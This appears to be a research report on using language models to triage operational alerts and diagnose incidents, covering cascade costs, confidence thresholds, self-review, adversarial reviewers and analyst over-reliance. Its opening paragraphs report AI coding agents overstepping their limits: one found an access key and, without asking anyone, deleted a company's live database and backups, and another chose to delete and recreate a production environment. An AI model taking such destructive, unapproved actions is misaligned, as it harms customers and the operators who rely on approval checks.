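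News reports can't provide an error rate, because they don't count the times an agent acted and nothing went wrong. They can show how much damage one mistaken belief can cause. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too. Customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect cars.

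According to The Indian Express's *'No warning, no confirmation'*, the agent encountered mismatched login details during a routine task, found an access key elsewhere in the system, and used it to delete a storage volume without asking anyone. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's later statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, and most of the story comes from the company's founder. But if the explanation is right, the agent acted on a wrong assumption about the system while trying to fix a small fault, and a human approval step could have prevented the deletion.

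Amazon disputes a press account of what caused an AWS outage in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder and based on four unnamed people, engineers let AWS's Kiro coding tool make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames a user error in setting access permissions, and says the outage affected one cost-reporting service in one region. Wrong permissions would explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon has since required a second person's review for access to live systems. AWS employees also told the newspaper about a second outage involving an AI agent, a claim Amazon calls entirely false.

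A human can also pass on a model's mistake. In one of a series of incidents at Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki (Fortune, 2026). Amazon says that this was the only one of the incidents on its shopping site that involved AI tools, and that AI was not the cause. Fortune reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the series, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

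## When is a cheap model enough, and when is a stronger one needed?

A cheap model can do most of the triage if it passes nearly every real alert to the next stage. An expensive model is better used for finding root causes, because a company has far fewer incidents than alerts. For familiar problems with many labeled examples, a conventional classifier or a small trained model often beats a large general one, but it can lose much of that advantage when the system or the type of problem changes.

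### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap model processes every alert and passes some on to a stronger model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) applied the idea in *FrugalGPT* to commercial language models, whose prices then differed by up to a factor of 100. Their system queries one model after another and stops when a small scoring model rates an answer as good enough. They report matching the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, but *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that the saving was 80% in one of *FrugalGPT*'s detailed examples.

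In triage, the cheap stage dismisses the alerts it judges harmless and passes on the rest. Let c be the cheap model's price per alert, s the strong model's price, and q the share of alerts passed on. Then

cost per alert = c + q·s.

Let r₁ be the share of real alerts that the cheap stage passes on, and r₂ the share of those that the strong stage escalates to a human. Then

overall recall = r₁·r₂.

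Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts are real. The cheap model forwards 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the harmless ones, so the strong model receives 95 real alerts and 495 harmless ones, 590 in all. If the strong model catches 90% of the real alerts it receives, it finds 85.5 on average. At $0.002 per alert for the cheap model and $1 for the strong one, the total cost is $20 + $590 = $610. Sending every alert to the strong model would cost $10,000.

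The strong model, however good, cannot recover the five real alerts that the cheap stage dismissed. If it would find 90 of the 100 by reading everything, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the cascade misses 4.5 more and saves $9,390, or about $2,090 for each additional miss. The cascade still finds 90 if the strong model would have missed the same five alerts anyway, but only 85 if it would have caught all five.

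Nearly all of the $610 pays for the strong model, and most of that goes to harmless alerts. Halving the share of harmless alerts that the cheap model passes on would save about $248, compared with $10 from halving the cheap model's price.

### Moving the passing threshold

Most cheap stages score how suspicious each alert is, and the operator sets the threshold for passing it on. A lower threshold lets through more real alerts and more harmless ones. This table adds a stricter and a looser threshold to the example, with made-up but plausible rates.

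| Setting | Real alerts passed on | Harmless alerts passed on | Real alerts found | Bill | Cost of each extra real alert found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 99 | 72.0 | $199 | — |
| As above | 95 | 495 | 85.5 | $610 | $30 |
| Loose | 99 | 1,980 | 89.1 | $2,099 | $414 |
| Strong model reads everything | 100 | 9,900 | 90.0 | $10,000 | $8,779 |

The strict setting saves money overall only if a missed problem costs less than $30. Beyond the loose setting, catching each extra real alert costs thousands of dollars, which may still be worth it if a miss means a long outage.

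*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) measured this trade-off on web requests, some of which carried attacks. One of the cheap stages it tested was Jev, a commercial "decision model" released in September 2026 that reads an input once and returns a probability instead of text. When Jev was allowed to escalate 5% of harmless requests, it escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in each of seven families. When it was allowed to escalate only 0.1% of harmless requests, it escalated between 82% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the family. Clef, a similar model, also escalated at least 97.6% of attacks at the 5% setting, but only between 68% and 91% at the 0.1% setting.

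*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes cascades that set the threshold to minimize cost while meeting the user's target for accuracy, precision or recall. For triage, the sensible target is recall. But the method treats the expensive model's answers as correct, so a cascade can meet its recall target and still miss real alerts that the expensive model would also dismiss.

A threshold chosen on past alerts may also fail on a new kind of problem. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained a small language model, ModernBERT, on every attack family except path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the website's folder. Across ten training runs, the model rated 37% to 60% of the path traversal requests less than 5% likely to be attacks, and it escalated only 50% to 81% of them. When its training included path traversal, it escalated nearly all of the same requests.

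Jev and Clef did not have this weakness, but their makers haven't disclosed their training data, which may include these public attacks. However, Jev passed on all nine attacks published after its release. But it also passed on 37% of requests in which the researchers had replaced the attack with ordinary values, so it was partly reacting to the form of the request.

### How the cheap stage chooses

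A cheap stage can pass on only the cases it is unsure about, instead of everything suspicious. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with log messages in *AdaptiveLog*. They estimated that a large cloud system writes about 200 million log lines an hour, and that GPT-4 would cost $60,000 an hour to read them. In their system, BERT, a much smaller language model, labels every log. BERT tends to give unstable answers when it is wrong, so the system estimates BERT's uncertainty and calls ChatGPT only when it is high. ChatGPT also receives examples of similar logs that BERT got wrong. Compared with sending every log to ChatGPT, this cut the cost of the large model by 73% and gave better results on six log-analysis tasks.

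A small model that is confident in a wrong answer may not pass the case to a stronger one, so researchers have tried several signals for when to do so. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes AutoMix, in which the small model checks its own answer, and Agreement-Based Cascading, which passes a question on when several answers disagree.

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested nine signals for deciding when to pass a question from one model to another, using eight models and five benchmarks. The best two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. His simulations suggest that adding a third or fourth model helps only when the signal reliably separates the current model's right answers from its wrong ones.

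The most accurate cheap model is therefore not always the best first stage of a cascade. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B performed worse on its own than Llama 3.3 70B, but cascades that started with the 405B model did better because it was better at recognizing its own errors.

### Cascades tested on alerts and logs

The most detailed cost figures for alerts come from Canale's simulated company. Each day, its systems produced 422,509 events, which detection software reduced to 4,732 warning signs and then 85 alerts, so the language model handled only 0.02% of the original volume. Running the detection software cost about $0.0001 a day in computing, while a single call to the cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cost about $0.0008.

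In Canale's small two-day test, limiting when a cheap model could close alerts prevented about as many missed attacks as switching to a model that cost ten times as much. Flash-Lite missed 17 attacks and cost $0.20, while Gemini 4 missed 12 and cost $1.99. When Flash-Lite could close an alert only with at least 90% confidence and a risk score below 0.9, it missed 11 and cost $0.14. However, this version had 7.3 false alerts a day, compared with 3.3 for Gemini 4.

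The result was similar in Canale's recommended design. With Flash-Lite, it missed one attack and left 11.1 false alerts a day, compared with no missed attacks and 5.8 false alerts with Gemini 4. Gemini 4 cost about $1 a day, so the extra cost was less than $0.20 for each false alert avoided, far less than a few minutes of an analyst's time costs. Once a first stage has cut the volume to about 80 alerts a day, the price of the second model hardly matters.

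The quality of the first stage matters much more, because no language model could recover the 82 attacks that the detection software missed in that design. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks behind a basic first stage and 67% behind a better one, with the same number of false alerts.

Studies of log messages also suggest that a large model needs to read only a small part of the data. *KRONE* (2026) reports strong detection accuracy while using a language model on 1.1% to 3.3% of its larger log collections. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) uses a short prompt to remove clearly normal logs before a fuller analysis. *LogCDM* (2026) makes no calls to a language model once it is in use.

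There is much less evidence on operational alerts. AlertGuardian, the internet company's triage system, is a cascade, but Yu and colleagues don't report how many real alerts its first filter removes. Kisielewicz and colleagues mention HydroJEV, which uses Jev as the first stage for alarms from industrial control systems, but give no miss rate.

### Where rules and conventional classifiers do well

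Rules are fast and cheap to run. Canale's simplest ones process about a million events a second on one processor core. Rules work best when a problem has a known, exact pattern, such as a disk that is 95% full. Tsegai and colleagues found that using more tokens did not reduce misses on one benchmark, but two rules would have caught almost all of its attack alerts.

Rules do badly on patterns their writers did not expect. After tuning the rules, Canale wrote ten new types of attack. The rules found 85% of attacks of the older types but only 22% of the new ones, and software that combined the rules with other signals found 97% and 30%. Kisielewicz and colleagues found a smaller gap when they used a public set of rules as the first stage of a cascade. The rules passed at least 89% of the attacks in every family to the next stage, but only 73% of attacks on recently discovered vulnerabilities.

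A classifier learns the pattern from labeled examples. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) compared trained and prompted models on logs from two supercomputers and a distributed file system. They trained on earlier logs and tested on later ones. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two small language models trained as classifiers, averaged about 98%. Models that were only prompted, with or without examples, averaged 58% to 61%.

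The prompted model appears to have been Llama 2 7B, which is old and small, so a current model might do far better. The result is still good evidence that a small classifier can be enough when the operator has labeled logs from the same system. But the operator should test it on each system, because GPT-2 Medium, the smallest model in the study, found 97% of the anomalies in one supercomputer's logs and 5% in the other's.

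### A comparison on money-laundering alerts

Banks have a similar triage problem, because their software flags many harmless payments as possible money laundering. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared rules, conventional classifiers and language models on artificial bank alerts. One classifier, a set of boosted decision trees, used summary figures such as payment amounts and the number of recipients. Another, a graph model, used the network of payments between accounts.

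The researchers tested the language model in three setups. The first gave it only the alert and its transactions. The second also let it retrieve customer details, bank policies and similar past cases. The third, the full system, added checks that changed or removed a key fact to see whether the decision changed as it should. The last two columns convert the reported precision and recall into counts for every 100 suspicious alerts.

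| Method | Precision | Recall | Suspicious alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 18% | 78% | 22 | 355 |
| Boosted trees | 42% | 66% | 34 | 91 |
| Graph model | 46% | 71% | 29 | 83 |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 40 | 134 |
| Language model with retrieval | 49% | 73% | 27 | 76 |
| Full system | 53% | 75% | 25 | 67 |

Without retrieval, the language model missed more suspicious alerts and escalated more harmless ones than either classifier. With retrieval, it slightly outperformed the graph model. The benefit may come mainly from the extra information, since the classifiers did not receive the policies and past cases as text. That would fit AlertGuardian's results, where company documents also made triage more accurate.

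Torres and colleagues don't name the language models, and their artificial alerts may be easier or harder than a bank's real ones. The small differences in the lower half of the table are therefore weak evidence, though the gap between the language model alone and the graph model is fairly large. Torres and colleagues recommend a cascade in which a cheap score selects the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts for the full system, but they did not test one. The rules had the highest recall, but they would still permanently lose 22 of every 100 suspicious alerts if used as the first stage at this threshold.

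### Small models trained for operations

An operator can also train a small language model to find root causes. In *OpsLLM*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their first training set contained 14,431 questions and answers from technical documents and 596 from faults they had injected into OnlineBoutique, the demonstration shop that Cloud-OpsBench also uses. They then used reinforcement learning on another 1,538 faults from the same shop, rewarding the model for naming the right component and fault type and for sound reasoning.

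| Test | Cases | OpsLLM-32B | Same model before training | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults used in training | 62 | 77.4% | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| New faults in the same shop | 300 | 79.0% | 8.7% | 10.3% |
| A public competition's faults | 365 | 32.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% |

OpsLLM did about as well on the 300 faults missing from its training data as on faults it had already seen, so it had not simply memorized individual cases. But the new faults came from the same shop and the same fault-injection process, so the test measured how well the model had learned this particular shop. The shop has 11 services, and He and colleagues name four main types of fault, such as an overloaded processor or lost network packets. That makes 44 combinations, each of which the 1,538 training cases would cover about 35 times on average.

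The scoring also favored a model trained on it, because an answer had to specify whether the fault affected one running copy of a service, the whole service or a machine. He et al. report that general models often named the right component at the wrong level, which counted as an error.

On the competition's faults, the trained model's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 69 percentage points to 11, and the best general model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, scored within five points of the trained model. Training still helped, since the small model had scored only 6% without it. On 50 faults in TrainTicket, the 14-billion-parameter version solved 32%, ten points more than before training. These results support training a small model for a stable system with many recorded faults, especially if the company can't send its telemetry to an outside provider. They don't show that small specialized models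 are generally better than large models at finding root causes.

A small model is also not always cheaper to run. Canale estimated that reserving a graphics processor for a 4-billion-parameter triage model would cost about $190 for two days, compared with about $2 for calls to Gemini 4 on the same alerts. Running its own model would save a company money only if it had many more alerts or already had a processor.

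### What a stronger model adds to a diagnosis

When Artificial Analysis and IBM launched their Kubernetes benchmark in May 2026, they reported the cost of each task as well as the score.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | $5.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40% | $1.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40% | $1.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37% | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30% | $2.23 |

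Price was a poor guide to quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 16 times as much as Gemma, a small open model, but scored seven points lower. Claude Opus 4.7 cost 38 times as much as Gemma and scored ten points higher. If the scores are roughly the percentage of incidents solved, Opus solves ten more incidents per 100 than Gemma for an extra $524, or about $52 for each additional correct diagnosis. That is small compared with the cost of a serious outage. However, ten points is only about six of the benchmark's 59 tasks, so the real advantage could be much smaller or larger.

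The same prices would be hard to justify for triage, because investigating all 10,000 alerts in the earlier example would cost $53,800 with Opus and $1,400 with Gemma.

A cascade saves less on diagnosis because the cheap model fails so often. Suppose Gemma tries every incident first and a perfect checker sends the 63% that Gemma gets wrong to Opus. The average cost would be $0.14 + 0.63 × $5.38, or $3.53, which is 34% less than using Opus for everything, and the score would be at least as high as Opus's. Without a way to recognize Gemma's mistakes, the operator could only choose which incidents to send to Opus at random. Sending half of them would cost $2.83 on average and score about 42%, barely better than GLM-5.1, which costs less than half as much.

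Such comparisons go out of date quickly. In Artificial Analysis' November table, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than May's most expensive model. An operator who chose Opus in May should therefore check whether a cheaper model is now good enough.

### Matching the tool to the task

| Task | Reasonable first choice | Closest direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Known problems with an exact pattern | Rules | Simulated attacks |
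| Frequent alerts with many labeled examples | Conventional classifier or small trained model | Public logs and artificial bank alerts |
| Repeated faults in a stable system | Small model trained on that system | One demonstration shop |
| Ambiguous alerts left after the first stage | Strong model with company records and limits on what it may dismiss | Simulated attacks |
| Root causes of unfamiliar incidents | Strong model | Benchmarks with injected faults |

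None of these tests both uses a company's ordinary operational alerts and reports how many real alerts each stage dismissed. They also don't compare rules, a classifier, a small model and a strong model on the same stream of such alerts. Operators can copy a cascade's design from the published work, but they have to measure the first stage's recall on their own alerts, including the ones it dismissed.

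## Can wrong answers be caught, by the system itself or by a human reviewer?

Checks catch some wrong answers, but the easiest checks to run are the weakest. A model often states nearly the same confidence for every diagnosis, and in a large test on security alerts, self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. In the same test, a separate reviewer removed most false escalations but caught none of the wrongly dismissed attacks. Human reviewers don't reliably catch errors either. In a trial with professional analysts, those who saw an agent's wrong dismissal accepted it 46% of the time.

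### Acting only on confident answers

An operator could let a system act when it is confident and send everything else to an engineer. This works only if the system is right more often when it is more confident. Its confidence is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% stated confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

Suppose a system with calibrated confidence diagnoses 100 incidents. Of the 20 diagnoses it makes with 95% confidence, 19 are right, as are 24 of the 30 at 80%, 18 of the 30 at 60% and 6 of the 20 at 30%. The operator sets the minimum confidence at which the system may act.

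| Lowest confidence for action | Incidents acted on | Wrong actions | Error rate among actions | Right diagnoses not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 1 | 5% | 48 |
| 80% | 50 | 7 | 14% | 24 |
| 60% | 80 | 19 | 24% | 6 |
| None | 100 | 33 | 33% | 0 |

A strict threshold reduces errors, but it also leaves engineers with most of the work, including 48 incidents that the system had diagnosed correctly.

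Calibration alone doesn't make this trade possible. A system that reported 67% for all 100 diagnoses would also be calibrated, but a threshold would accept all of them or none. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two code-review agents. One reports 70% confidence every time, and the other reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.03. The score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

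The operator also has to set the threshold using past cases, and a small sample can make the error rate look lower than it is. One error in 20 cases is compatible with a true error rate as high as 22%. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore calculates an upper limit on the error rate at each threshold, then accepts as many answers as it can while keeping that limit below the operator's target.

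The target has to apply to the incidents the system acts on, rather than to all incidents. In the table's first row, wrong actions make up 1% of all incidents but 5% of actions. A system that acted on only two of 100 incidents and got both wrong would have an error rate of just 2% over all incidents. Li (2026) warns in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* that bounds on overall risk have this kind of built-in limit whenever they are used to decide what to automate.

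### Confidence in incident diagnoses

An early method for estimating confidence in root causes comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*. They used more than 100,000 past incidents from one company. The method doesn't need access to the model that made the diagnosis, only to its text:

1. A search finds past incidents similar to the new one, about 15 on average, along with their recorded causes.
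2. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these incidents provide enough evidence to judge the new one, then answers yes or no many times. The share of yes answers is the first score.
3. GPT-4 rates the proposed cause against the same past incidents. The average rating is the second score.
4. A program converts the two scores into a confidence level, using 2,000 other incidents to find the conversion that best matches how often the diagnoses were right.

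GPT-4's proposed causes were right 43% of the time, and the method's confidence in them differed from their actual accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. The method first scored whether past incidents contained enough evidence to judge a cause, which helped because GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones when evidence was scarce. Without that score, the gap was 16 points, and with only the unconverted rating of the cause, it was 26.

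Human labelers then checked the diagnoses the method had given 80% to 100% confidence and judged 86% of them close to the recorded cause, so the method picked out a much more reliable group. But GPT-4 both estimated the confidence and decided which answers counted as right in the main test. The method also depends on a large archive of similar incidents, which may not exist for a new kind of fault.

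Asking the model for a confidence score has worked poorly in more recent systems. The prototype of *ARGUS* (2026), a system for diagnosing Kubernetes incidents, included one, but its developers removed it because it was uncalibrated and changed between runs of the same scenario. They replaced it with a label based on the share of tool calls that succeeded and on whether troubleshooting guides, similar incidents or other company files contributed. This label is repeatable, but it reflects how smoothly the investigation ran rather than whether the diagnosis is correct. In the slow checkout example, every query could succeed and the agent could still wrongly blame the payment service.

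*Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) is the closest recent test of stated confidence. It used models to diagnose Wi-Fi connection problems from 87 recordings of network traffic. The stated confidence was exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases, however difficult the case was, so no confidence threshold can separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones among those cases. The share may differ for cloud incidents, which are a broader problem than Wi-Fi faults, but ARGUS's developers had the same problem.

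A system can also report that it hasn't settled on an answer. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, built an agent that lists rival explanations, checks claims for and against each one, and can end by requesting more evidence or reporting that it is stuck. It completed 62 of 66 real incidents, compared with 65 for a version without these features, but its average score for answer quality was higher, at 57.7 compared with 51.0. A judge assigned the scores using reference accounts of the incidents. The agent reported being stuck in only three cases, too few to show that it withholds an answer when that answer would be wrong.

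### Asking the model to check its own work

Tsegai and colleagues tested five methods on ALERT-BENCH. Two of them, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, include a self-review. Combining the researchers' figures gives the numbers of right and wrong decisions before each review.

| Method | Wrong decisions repaired | Right decisions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 of 117 (14%) | 79 of 1,130 (7%) |
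| Chain-of-Verification | 25 of 120 (21%) | 132 of 1,127 (12%) |

Both reviews were about twice as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. They still did harm, because the model had started with almost ten right decisions for every wrong one. If a is the accuracy before review, w the chance that the review changes a wrong decision and c the chance that it changes a right one, then with only two possible answers

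change in accuracy = (1 − a)w − a·c.

At 90% accuracy, a review has to be nine times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one to break even. At 50% accuracy, Self-Refine's rates would have produced a small gain. Self-review could therefore help more with root causes, which models often get wrong, than with triage. But most of the possible replacements for a wrong diagnosis are also wrong, and the rates might be quite different for root causes.

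The reviews also made different kinds of mistakes. Self-Refine turned 73 dismissals into escalations, and its false escalations rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without finding any new record. In those cases, the model reread the same evidence, along with the reasoning behind its first decision, and interpreted the evidence differently. A request for criticism can prompt a change even when nothing is wrong, and it can't supply a missing fact. If an agent investigating the slow checkout page never opened the configuration history, rereading its notes won't reveal the change at 14:02.

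Taking a majority vote over several runs of the model has a related weakness, because the runs can share a bias. Henry and colleagues generated nine candidate diagnoses for each recording. The majority vote labeled half of the confirmed failures "no issue" or "insufficient evidence", even when one candidate had found the fault. The combined precision and recall score for the cited evidence fell from 0.912 with a single run to 0.842 with voting. Human experts scored 0.871.

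When a further step compared all the candidates with the recorded traffic, the score rose to 0.957. That step could also use notes from human experts, so the gain may not come from the model alone. Still, the result suggests that checking several candidates against evidence is more useful than only taking a vote among them.

### A separate reviewer

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA so that the reviewer doesn't see the reasoning behind the decision. AIDA has four roles:

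- The Strategist chooses what to look up and proposes a decision, citing the records that support it.
- The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software, and it records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed.
- The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for unsupported claims, contrary evidence and gaps.
- The Judge compares the proposal and the challenge with the evidence. It then decides, or asks the Strategist for another round of searches.

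The Judge applies a stricter standard to dismissals. It can dismiss an alert only if the evidence supports a harmless explanation for the activity, or if the investigation is complete enough to justify closing it. A search that finds nothing isn't enough. AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while each of the five simpler methods missed at least 40%. AIDA escalated 230 alerts, 18.4% of the total, and only 12 of them were harmless.

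The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time. In one case, the Strategist proposed with 95% confidence that seven successful mail logins to the same account within three minutes were an attack. All the logins came from one internal address and none had failed, which is the pattern a mail program produces when it reconnects. The Judge dismissed the alert after the Adversary raised this objection.

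In all 31 corrections, the Strategist had proposed escalating a harmless alert. The Judge never overturned a proposal to dismiss an attack. An operator could not have used the Adversary's confidence to spot the seven missed attacks, because the Adversary rated its challenge at 0.2 or lower in every case where the Judge agreed with the Strategist.

Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles one at a time on a smaller set of 300 alerts. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

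| Roles that reason about the alert | Who decides | Attacks missed, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Strategist | 4 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary | Adversary | 3 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | Judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | Judge | 4 | 1 |

The Strategist alone missed as few attacks as the full system while using less than a fifth of the tokens. Most of AIDA's advantage on missed attacks therefore seems to come from a better first investigation, and the review mainly reduces false escalations. Differences of one or two missed attacks are too small to interpret. Only the difference between the full system and the version without a Judge was statistically clear.

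A small model can be enough to run AIDA. With Qwen3.5 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, AIDA missed 4 of 54 attacks and escalated one harmless alert, as it did with GPT-4.1. But a model's size didn't reliably predict how well it performed. GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attacks, and Gemma 4 31B missed none but escalated 31 harmless alerts. Llama 3.1 8B missed 49 attacks, and additional rounds of investigation corrected 18 of its decisions but made 33 correct ones wrong.

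The 3.1% figure is probably optimistic, because Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts they then used to test it. The improvement is also confined to two large web scans. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts from other activity, the same number as the direct prompt. With the same instructions, it missed 1 of 20 attack alerts in a second staged attack from the same collection of datasets. This is encouraging, but with only 20 alerts, the true miss rate could be over 20%. The missed alert was the directory-enumeration request described earlier, and all three reasoning roles accepted the incomplete evidence.

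There is less evidence on having a separate reviewer check diagnoses. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), agents diagnosed faults in a simulated appliance, and a second model rated how sound their explanations were. Its ratings were at least 24% higher when the diagnosis was right. When agents revised their explanations in response to these ratings, their first diagnosis became more accurate with two of three open models.

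### How often analysts notice a wrong dismissal

Supervised operation depends on a human to reject wrong answers. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) describes the risk that analysts rely too much on automation and stop looking for information that would confirm or contradict it.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured this for a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as phishing (attempts to trick the recipient). In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 real emails. Of these analysts, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 saw neither. The rest received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know about the agent.

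The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue. One was a "harmless" verdict on a malicious email, with a generic justification that fitted the email's content. The other was a "malicious" verdict on a harmless email.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Number in queue | Analysts wrong, with verdict | Analysts wrong, without verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
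| Malicious | Malicious | 4 | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted) | 1 | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 19 | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 1 | 54% | 48% |

Seeing a wrong "harmless" verdict from the agent made analysts almost three times as likely to miss a malicious email. A wrong "malicious" verdict made no clear difference, which supports Bono's claim that analysts don't simply approve the agent's warnings. They seem to defer to the agent mainly when it labels an email harmless.

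These rates imply that analysts still made fewer mistakes overall with the agent's verdicts, about four per queue instead of eight. Analysts working alone made more because they flagged a third of the harmless emails. Both groups missed an average of about 0.9 of the five malicious emails per queue, so all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

The result also shows why an operator can't multiply two separately measured miss rates to estimate how many malicious emails will get past both an agent and an analyst. Suppose the agent misses 20% of malicious emails and the analyst, working alone, misses 17%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the analyst's review of the agent's dismissals would leave 3.4% of malicious emails undetected (0.20 × 0.17). With the 46% miss rate that Bono measured for such reviews, 9.2% would remain undetected (0.20 × 0.46).

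Analysts rejected 54% of the agent's wrong dismissals, so if the agent wrongly dismissed 20 of 100 malicious emails, reviewing its dismissals would recover about 11. Bono still concludes that analysts gain little from this review, since they mostly agree with the agent's dismissals. Microsoft's product already closes the dismissed emails without review. Whether review justifies the analysts' time depends on how much harm a missed email would do.

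The 46% is uncertain because each analyst saw only one planted dismissal, and the true rate could be between about a third and 60%. The analysts had also been told that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right, which made it reasonable to accept most of them. A borrowed justification may be easier or harder to recognize as wrong than one the agent wrote for its own mistake.

### Wrong diagnoses and engineers

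No published experiment appears to have given on-call engineers wrong root causes and counted how many they rejected. Studies of programmers fixing bugs are a rough substitute. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a small study, programmers without a language model did as well as or better than those with GPT-4o mini on most measures. The model helped novices with simple bugs and experts who could quickly judge its suggestions. Others wasted time following suggestions that looked reasonable. GPT-4o mini is an old and weak model, so a current one would probably help more people, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to recognize.

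Trust in a tool depends partly on its early performance. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people triaging a simulated series of alerts with an AI tool. After a run of good advice, many participants began accepting recommendations with little checking. Those who saw an early mistake often kept overriding the tool even after it improved. A company could therefore get different results from the same system depending on how well it performs at first.

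### Is there a minimum useful accuracy?

Research on over-reliance long predates language models. Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of experiments with imperfect automated aids is often cited for the claim that people do worse with an aid than without it when its reliability is below about 70%. That threshold is a poor rule for triage or root-cause analysis, even if it is right as an average for those experiments.

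In triage, a system can be right most of the time and still make the errors that matter. The direct prompt on ALERT-BENCH was right about 93% of the time, well above the threshold, but missed 40% of attacks. In Bono's trial, the verdicts were right for 23 of 25 emails, or 92%. With them, analysts made fewer mistakes in total, as expected above the threshold, but were much worse at catching the one email that had been wrongly dismissed.

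For diagnosis, the time needed to check an answer matters as much as accuracy. In the earlier calculation of diagnosis time, an agent with 40% accuracy saved far more time than one with 80% accuracy, because its answers were quicker to check and its evidence was useful even when the answers were wrong.

### When an explanation helps

A fluent explanation can hide an error instead of revealing it. Zhang and colleagues describe machines that became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. GPT-4 blamed outdated firmware and recommended updating it, but the actual cause was a fault in how the operating system assigned processors to groups. GPT-4's explanation sounds plausible, and Zhang and colleagues note that engineers often can't tell at first sight whether such an answer is right.

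The wording of an explanation can also affect whether people accept the advice. In the simulation by Malamas and Koutras, participants were more likely to accept advice given in assertive language than advice with qualifications, and some cited the tool's tone as their reason.

Explanations help when they make a mistake easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this with mazes in which the AI's suggested route sometimes crossed a wall. People relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation highlighted the crossing in color. A maze is an easy case, because anyone who sees the crossing knows the route is wrong. An incident report comes closest to the maze when it places a claim beside the measurement that could refute it. A reviewer who would struggle to judge "The payment service is overloaded" alone can easily reject it next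 to a graph showing the service's processor is idle.

Citations help a reviewer check a diagnosis only if they point to the right evidence. In one test from *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a system for Kubernetes failures, the model named the right cause of a blocked network lookup in all five runs but never cited the log line that showed it. An engineer who followed the citations would have examined the wrong object and might have rejected a correct diagnosis.

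A citation can also be accurate and still not support the conclusion. Henry and colleagues describe a device that failed to look up a web address over a secure connection, then succeeded over an ordinary one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly cited the failed attempt but wrongly concluded that the lookup had failed. A reviewer who checked only the cited records would have agreed, because the later success that disproved the diagnosis was not among them.

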